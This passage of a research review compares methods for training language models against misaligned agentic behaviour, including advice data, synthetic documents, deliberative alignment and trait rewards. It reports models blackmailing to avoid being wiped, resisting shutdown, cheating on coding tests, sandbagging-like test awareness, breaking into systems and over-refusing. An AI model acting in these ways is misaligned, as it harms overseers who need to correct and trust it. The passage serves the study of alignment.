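| 6 | Have Claude reread the transcript alongside the relevant section and rewrite the response | A reply that also explains what the trainees stand to lose |

The team used Claude Sonnet 4 for generation rather than the more capable Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove. For step 4, they told Claude that real users rarely introduce themselves, organise their messages well or explain everything, and that system prompts should not claim abilities the model can detect it lacks.

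| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned-behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Honeypots, plain responses | about 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, best added instructions | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice, all six steps | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice without step 4 | not stated | 2% |
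| Advice without step 6 | not stated | 19% |

The 1% rate for the full advice dataset is inferred from Kutasov and colleagues' description of the fall from 19% as nineteenfold, although they write in their introduction that advice training reduced the rate "to zero". Either way, 3 million tokens of advice did as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots, about 28 times as much data. Dropping the prompt rewriting made no difference beyond the margin of error.

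The last row is the most informative. Without the final rewrite, advice training left the rate at 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22%. The unrewritten responses were already ethical advice from an assistant instructed to follow the constitution, and advice on a dilemma usually includes reasons, so having explanations in the data was apparently not enough to lower the rate much.

The effect of the rewriting is less clear. Claude's task in step 6 was to align the response with the constitution as far as possible, which it could do by giving better reasons, recommending something else, being more careful or deferring more to the people in charge. Neither post shows a response before and after rewriting. To separate these effects, a developer could train on rewrites that changed only the explanation or only the recommendation.

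The advice data differs from the tests in form, since its conversations involve no emails to send and no threat to the assistant, but it is closer in subject. According to the appendix, the pipeline begins by giving the model a summary of the behaviour the team is worried about, a willingness to take extreme action for its own interests, and asking for relevant principles. The instructions added in step 5 include the part of the constitution about being safe. The randomly chosen sample, in which the power-grid architect wants automated defences to act with less human approval, is also about oversight. It is still impressive that the model applied a lesson from advice to autonomous action, but the team had designed the data to target this failure.

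The technical post includes an example of a model's reasoning in the blackmail test after this training. The model goes through five options, rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics, and accepts the wipe as a legitimate decision by the company's leaders. A model without the training calls blackmail "an ethical gray area" and goes ahead with it. The original test prompts tell the model to deliberate before it acts, so the training may work by improving this written deliberation. Running the test without letting the model deliberate first would show whether the better behaviour depends on it. If it does, the gain could shrink in settings where the model acts immediately.

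The dataset's small size is weaker evidence for the value of training on reasons than it appears. In later work on automating alignment research, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best solution used just over 2,000 examples, built from simple templates or public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. The benchmarks were different, but a small dataset can evidently have a large effect without a pipeline like this one.

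### Documents and stories

The third set of experiments starts from a theory about why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. Nearly all their safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI, much of which comes from science fiction. In one version of the research-sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the theory, since safety training would have tied good behaviour to the name Claude.

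To change those expectations, the team trained base models on synthetic documents and then on a small set of general chats, which taught them the chat format. It trained the comparison models only on the chats. In a first experiment, training on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow the constitution significantly reduced misaligned behaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail or anything like the tests.

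The larger collection also contained documents that discuss the constitution. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided them into several thousand subtypes and drafted texts for each. A fresh instance then rewrote every draft, and a scoring step removed those that didn't fit the constitution. Anthropic asked for some neutral or critical documents as well as favourable ones. It also prohibited overused names such as Chen and Sarah, to guard against the kind of repetition that Google DeepMind had found in its own synthetic documents.

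In about 12,000 further stories (30 million tokens), narrators explained the AI's decisions and described its state of mind. Many showed the AI setting boundaries or coping with criticism in difficult but ordinary conversations. Adding these stories to the earlier documents cut blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The best mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Another mixture, of over 300 million tokens, lowered it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the team added more documents.

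These percentages cover only the blackmail test, and the models had received far less chat training than Sonnet 4, so the results aren't comparable with the 3% from the honeypots or the 1% from the advice.

Since the comparison models read no extra documents, the improvement could have come from the narrated reasons, from knowledge of the constitution or from many examples of AIs behaving well. The team acknowledges that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have been enough. Claude could easily produce a control by retelling each story with the same events but without the explanations. In Daniel's story, the assistant would still decline to write the misleading letter, but the narrator would not say why.

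In a better-controlled comparison, the team turned each document into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the document's content, lightly rephrased. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and invented fewer details about it than models trained on the chats. On open-ended questions the difference was small. The content was nearly the same, so the format must have affected how well the models learned facts. But both formats included whatever reasons the documents gave, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of including reasons.

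A model can also learn to recite a constitution without following it. Experimental models that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer open-ended questions better and blackmail less, which the team takes as a sign that they had partly absorbed the content. However, the models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of text, so a larger corpus could have improved each of the three scores separately. The trained models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference.

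### Whether the gains last through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning comes after these stages and could undo their effects. The team tested this on four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model. One had trained only on general chat and tool use. The other three had first trained on the constitution documents, then each on a different dataset: the same general data, high-quality examples of avoiding harm, or answers about the model's own values and beliefs. All four then went through reinforcement learning, and the versions that started out better aligned were still better aligned at the end.

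The first two versions differ only in the documents, so this is good evidence that the documents' effect lasts. The test is fairly easy, though, because the later training pushed in the same direction as the documents. The team used training environments that target harmlessness because these were the most likely to reduce misconduct. Environments that reward a model for finishing a task by any available means would be a harder test. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

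Another experiment improved behaviour without adding reasons. The team took simple harmlessness environments and added definitions of tools the assistant didn't need and longer, more varied system prompts, but left the users' requests unchanged. Mixing these environments in made honeypot scores improve somewhat faster during reinforcement learning. The team concludes that variety in training data matters. Variety could also explain part of the improvement from the documents and the advice.

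### Evidence from wider tests

The team's best evidence comes from a test that none of the datasets imitated, Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. In it, one model plays the user and sets up situations, including tools and invented tool results, and another grades the conversations for traits such as deception or help with misuse. On an older version of this assessment, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. It beat models trained on about 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypots, even though the model trained on the larger honeypot dataset had matched it on the three original tests. In the short post, Kutasov and colleagues say that training on honeypots did not improve this broader score.

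Training on the advice had therefore taught the model something more general. This doesn't show that the reasons were responsible, because the larger honeypot dataset also used the added instructions that drew out ethical deliberation. The datasets differed in the kind of situation, who faced the dilemma, and whether Claude had rewritten the response to fit the constitution. Any of these differences could explain the better score.

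Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the honeypots, and it took a deceptive action only twice in about 52,000 runs of the original tests. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) then tested it on 35 new office scenarios with less obvious threats and no deadlines. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7.0% of 875 runs, while Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic trained after adopting the newer methods, did so in 0.2%. GPT-5 mini scored the runs, and it agreed well with a human expert on the 105 runs that both scored (kappa = 0.79).

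Outside researchers wrote those scenarios, so the comparison is a useful check on Anthropic's own results. It doesn't show which change in training caused the difference, because the two Claude models differ in many ways. The rate for OpenAI's models also fell, from 12.5% for GPT-5.4 to 4.2% for GPT-5.5.

Models also increasingly recognise tests, which complicates the results. Sonnet 4.5's responses often included comments that it seemed to be in a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more, though no more than Sonnet 4 had. The short post says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Anthropic left the full results of the agentic misalignment tests out of its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* because the model so often remarked that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic did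 not trust the results as evidence of safety. Training on thousands of honeypots could plausibly make a model better at recognising new ones. Training on advice to users seems less likely to do so, which is another advantage.

Kutasov and colleagues accept that their tests cover a limited set of failures, that they worked mostly with small and mid-sized models, and that other laboratories may get different results. They also say that they don't fully understand why several of the methods work, which is harder to reconcile with their conclusion that "the model must learn why that behavior makes sense." The wider assessment is also limited. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during misconfigured security tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment that severe.

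## Results from other laboratories on explanations in alignment training

Other laboratories have also trained models on reasons, and some of them ran comparisons that Anthropic did not. OpenAI's method came first, in 2024.

### Reasoning that cites a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models, which reason privately before they answer, to apply its safety policies:

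1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gave a model safety-related prompts, with the relevant policy text in the system prompt, and collected the reasoning and answers. A judge model with access to the policy filtered them.
3. It deleted the policy text from the prompts and ran SFT on the rest, so that the model learned both what the policy contains and how to apply it.
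4. It continued with reinforcement learning, with the same judge model supplying rewards.

Kutasov and colleagues later used the same device in their honeypots. OpenAI contrasts its method with Constitutional AI, which doesn't train the model on the text of its principles.

In OpenAI's main example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments for a website without the police tracing them. The o1 model decodes the message, reasons that its policy rules out helping people break the law, and declines. For the request about Daniel, a similar reasoning trace might note that the policy forbids helping users mislead third parties and that the letter would mislead the new firm. Such a trace would cite a rule without explaining why it exists, whereas the rationale in the record about Daniel gives a reason, the risk to the trainees.

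OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at resisting attempts to trick it, and that it refused fewer harmless requests. These models differ in far more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show what the cited policies contributed. OpenAI also ran ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time. The one-sentence summary in the paper's introduction, reprinted in the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3*, is that training on the reasoning "provides a strong prior", which reinforcement learning then refines. That finding is about the two training stages, and to learn whether citing the policy matters, OpenAI would have to compare the same answers with and without the citations.

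Later work on open models gives mixed support for training on rules. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared detailed safety rules with illustrative cases. They conclude that models generalise better from varied cases than from a fixed list of rules, and their method made models safer while reducing needless refusals. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that putting safety rules directly into the training data didn't help. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in models trained with deliberative alignment to the base model.

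Training on reasoning seems to change how a model refuses. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models with ordinary SFT, SFT that included reasoning, and ORPO. They found that how a model computes a refusal internally depends on the training method as well as the safety data.

### Gemini's traits and the "why" step

Google DeepMind used four out-of-distribution tests to evaluate training on its synthetic chats and documents about Gemini's traits. The chats were single exchanges in which a user asked for difficult advice, and each test differed from them in at least one major way.

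| Test | What could go wrong | Main difference from the training chats |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion validation | A model playing a therapist confirms a client's delusions | Pressure builds over many turns |
| ODCV | The model breaks a constraint to meet a target | The model uses tools and is under pressure to perform |
| Agentic misalignment | The model leaks information or takes similar steps | It handles emails and faces a conflict of goals or a threat to its autonomy |
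| Audit agents | The model violates one of its traits | An auditor model changes tactics over five turns |

Training on the chats improved all four results, by amounts the team calls mild to significant. Training on the documents improved most of them, often adding to the gains from the chats. General capabilities were mostly unchanged. The team used the auditor test to refine its method, so the improvement on that test is weaker evidence than the improvements on the other three.

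The documents were much harder to get right. The team went many weeks without a positive result, often because the model lost general capabilities. A model that can no longer call tools can also look well behaved on an agentic test, since it can't take the harmful action. Starting from a model that had only been pretrained seemed to help, because it had no chat skills to lose.

Models could state the traits before they acted on them. The team asked abstract questions, such as "What are three important values?", and scored each point in the answer by how closely it matched a listed trait. Early models trained on documents improved on this test but didn't reliably show the traits in conversation. Documents taught this recall much better than chats did, although chats changed behaviour more dependably. A model trained on documents about honesty might list honesty among its values and still write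 the misleading letter about Daniel.

The team also recommends planning three things before writing each document: the trait it should show, how Gemini's actions will show it, and why those actions count as an example. A character might quote Gemini's explanation, an observer might infer the reason, or the consequences might make it obvious. This advice is a judgement from practice, not the result of an ablation. The team noticed that only its successful document sets had this step, but those sets also had harsher critiques, fewer repeated plots and a fuller description of how to trade traits off against one another. Any of these changes could explain the success.

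The chats had no step for planning explanations, though some answers probably gave reasons anyway, since good advice tends to. The data with planned explanations gave less consistent results than the chats.

The team didn't test whether these gains would survive reinforcement learning, but some indirect evidence suggests they might. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT, and finds very similar scores on safety tests.

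### Documents about AIs that choose well or badly

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that a model learns from text about AI how an AI is supposed to act, then acts that way. Anthropic's theory that Claude learned from science fiction to expect AIs to behave badly is one version of it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying only the text about AI.

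The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. Of these questions, 2,671 were based on articles and podcasts. For each of those, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar scenario chose well and about 2,800 in which it chose badly. The documents included the AI's reasons for avoiding the other action. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

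| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs choosing badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs choosing well | 9% | 6% |

Adding the good examples helped far more than removing the bad ones, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions and persisted after SFT and DPO. With a system prompt for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

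OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a stronger model. The team made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs chose well, another on the same number in which AIs chose badly, and the third on neither set. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

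On the two-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found. On seven chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad documents mostly scored similarly, with two exceptions. The version trained on good documents did better on a blackmail test, and the version trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

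Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Similar to o4-mini |
| Tokens of documents | About 5.5 billion, or 500 million in versions that added them late | About 340 million |
| Timing | Throughout pretraining, or near its end | After pretraining |
| Other text mixed in | Yes | No |
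| Later training | SFT and DPO, including safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning, without safety examples |
| Reasoning before the answer | No | Yes |
| Tests | Two-choice questions | The same questions, plus chat and agentic tests |

The results probably differ mainly because the tests did. OpenAI also found an effect on the questions that Tice and colleagues used, but the effect disappeared on kinds of test that Tice and colleagues never ran. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for realistic agentic tests. The amount of text is a less likely explanation. When Tice and colleagues added only 500 million tokens of good examples at the very end, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after SFT and DPO, close to the 13.2% for the model trained on such examples throughout. Reasoning training may also have weakened the effect,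 but OpenAI's models started with much higher scores on these questions, which left less room for a difference.

Surprisingly, after SFT and DPO, the model that Tice and colleagues had trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Similarly, OpenAI's version with bad examples did at least as well on every chat test as the version without documents. One hypothesis from the OpenAI team is that documents about misbehaviour make the subject more salient to the model, which helps it learn good behaviour later. If so, the documents' topic may matter more than which choice they defend.

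The negative result shows that adding reasons to a document isn't enough to make its lesson carry over. It doesn't show that reasons are useless, because neither experiment compared these documents with versions that left the reasons out. Anthropic's largest mixture was about the same size as OpenAI's and greatly reduced blackmail, but its documents discussed the constitution of the model being trained, while OpenAI's described fictional AIs. Anthropic also measured blackmail after light chat training, and blackmail was the one chat test on which OpenAI's good examples beat its bad ones.

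### Rewarding good behaviour directly

OpenAI had more success when it rewarded good behaviour without supplying explanations. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in areas such as health, law and engineering. Many involved competing values. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would mean updating the robots' firmware while most are working.

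Each conversation came with a rubric. In the robot case, it required the answer to choose the least risky workable plan, limit any update to a few idle robots, and state the remaining risk. The team replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement-learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained for the same amount on the standard mixture alone. Three further runs varied the 5%.

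| Conversations in the 5% | What earned a reward | Result compared with the standard mixture |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | The traits | Better on 44 of 53 outside tests |
| Health only | Beneficial behaviour | Better on 17 of 19 non-health tests |
| All except health and science | The traits | Similar gains on health and mental-health tests |
| All areas | General helpfulness and following instructions | No significant gain on any of 10 tests |

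The average gain across the 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty tests showed statistically significant improvements, and three showed significant declines. The most surprising result came from the health-only run, whose added data had nothing to do with code. It raised the score for not cheating from 0.136 to 0.400 on coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating.

Most experiments on explanations lack a control like the last run in the table, which used the same conversations and changed only the reward. The gains disappeared in that run, so they must have come from what the team rewarded, not from the subject matter of the prompts.

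Part of the improvement came from greater caution. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But when the team counted only items that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on 14 of the 16 tests drawn from real user traffic, so it is less likely to have merely learned to recognise artificial tests. The published error bars don't cover variation between training runs.

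The training data contained no explanations for the model to copy. The model wrote its own answers, and only the grader used the rubrics. Jagadeesh and colleagues add in a summary post that they did not first train the model on synthetic documents to bring out the target behaviour. The effects of rewarding behaviour can therefore generalise widely without supplied rationales.

The model could still earn rewards for explanations it wrote itself. One of the 15 traits, "metacognitive transparency", is the ability to explain one's own thinking, and many good answers to hard requests include a reason. In one test, a user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine asks only for calming films. The baseline model lists films, while the trained model first explains that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The team could test whether such explanations contributed to the wider gains by dropping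 the transparency trait and giving no credit for reasons in the other rubrics. If the gains remained, rewarding the choice alone would be enough.

### Reasoning that makes models less safe

Explanations can also make a model behave worse, even when they are about arithmetic and lead to the right answer. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on maths problems and then sent them harmful requests. A judge model scored each response for harm from 1 to 5, and the misalignment rate was the share scoring 3 or more. This rate measures willingness to help with harmful requests, not the blackmail and sabotage in Anthropic's tests.

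Training on school maths problems with worked solutions raised the rate by about 5 percentage points on average. To check whether exposure to maths text was responsible, the team made a version in which the model only had to copy information from the same problems. Training on this version hardly changed the rate.

The team suspected particular habits of reasoning that it had often noticed in models: looking for confirmation of their first idea, relying on familiar shortcuts, or settling for partly following the instructions. It used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite a set of long maths solutions into two versions of similar length, one with these habits included and one with them removed. Averaged over the eight models, training on solutions with the habits raised the misalignment rate by about 15 points, compared with about 2 points for solutions without them. The second figure would have been negative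 but for Mixtral, whose rate rose by 29 points even without the habits. The version with the habits led to more misalignment than the version without them in seven of the eight models.

This is one of the better-controlled results on explanation text, because both sets of solutions used the same problems, the same rewriting model and roughly the same length. It suggests that a model can learn a way of reasoning from one subject and apply it in another. A filter that checks only final answers would keep both sets, because their answers are correct.

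The invented rationale for the misleading letter has the first of these habits. It starts from the letter the user wants and lists points in its favour, namely that HR has already ruled and that the user thinks Daniel has learned from it. Yan and colleagues' result is a reason to worry about training on many such rationales, even when the label is right.

### Independent tests with the reasons removed

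*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, July 2026) tested Anthropic's claim on a small scale, with some of the missing controls. The researchers began with a trivial behaviour, putting the final answer in a box. They trained a small Qwen model on maths solutions with boxed answers, then measured how often it boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

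| Training data | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| The sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, then the solution | 94.5% |
| The same, but with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| An unrelated sentence, then the solution | 62.5% |

The stated rule made the behaviour spread almost everywhere. But a filler sentence unrelated to boxes, saying that the question was one of a larger set, produced 62% of the same gain. Other filler sentences produced less, the weakest about 13%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the filler sentences' effect. Had they not tested these sentences, they could easily have credited the whole gain to the stated rule.

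The sentence also gives a rule without explaining why answers belong in boxes. It probably works because the trained model writes it out and then acts consistently with it. Adding the sentence to the start of a response also made the model more likely to box its answer. The sentence didn't have to come first, since the effect persisted when the researchers spread its placement over the first five sentence positions.

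Two further experiments used richer behaviours and full explanations. In one, a model learned to give weight to animal suffering when answering questions about food, pests or pets. The researchers trained it on three versions of the responses:

- **One-shot:** GPT-4.1 wrote a response from a description of the principle.
- **Rewrite:** GPT-4.1 revised the response to make the reasons about animals more explicit.
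- **Stripped:** the practical recommendation stayed the same, but ordinary practical reasons replaced the ones about animals.

Models trained on the one-shot and rewritten responses showed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts than the model trained on stripped responses. This comparison is close to the control missing from Anthropic's experiments, which would change only the reasons and keep the recommendation fixed. However, the judge scored how much concern each response expressed, and removing the reasons about animals from the training data also removes most of the expressions of concern, so the stripped model was bound to score lower. A fairer test would measure whether the models recommend different actions, such as a humane trap instead of poison.

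The other experiment trained a model to argue against its own shutdown, an unwanted trait chosen for study. The rewritten responses, which gave the most explicit reasons, produced the strongest effect across 36 scenarios with an auditor model. The stripped responses still argued for keeping the model running, on grounds such as unfinished work, so the experiment compares different kinds of reasons, not responses with and without reasons. It also shows that explanations can strengthen an unwanted trait as well as a good one.

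De la Fuente and Conmy found that the results also depend on which model writes the reasons. When the small Qwen model trained on rewrites by GPT-4.1 instead of its own, it learned the traits more strongly but lost more accuracy on graduate science questions. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered accuracy, while those by a larger Qwen model did little harm, so the loss seems to come from unfamiliar style rather than the quality of the writer. A developer who compares a dataset with reasons by a stronger model to one without reasons could therefore mistake this loss for an effect of including reasons.

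Adding ordinary answers written by the model being trained to its training data can prevent most of the loss. The researchers tried this on a larger Qwen model that was learning a philosophy of impermanence from Claude's reasoning, which they hoped would stop it from acting in its own interest. With the mixture, the model recovered most of its science score and still behaved well in agentic tests. When they added the ordinary answers only afterwards, the science score recovered but the good behaviour weakened. Later fine-tuning on harmless data could also erase the good behaviour. It lasted better in models that had first trained on documents about the philosophy, or on the mixture, than in models trained only on Claude's responses.
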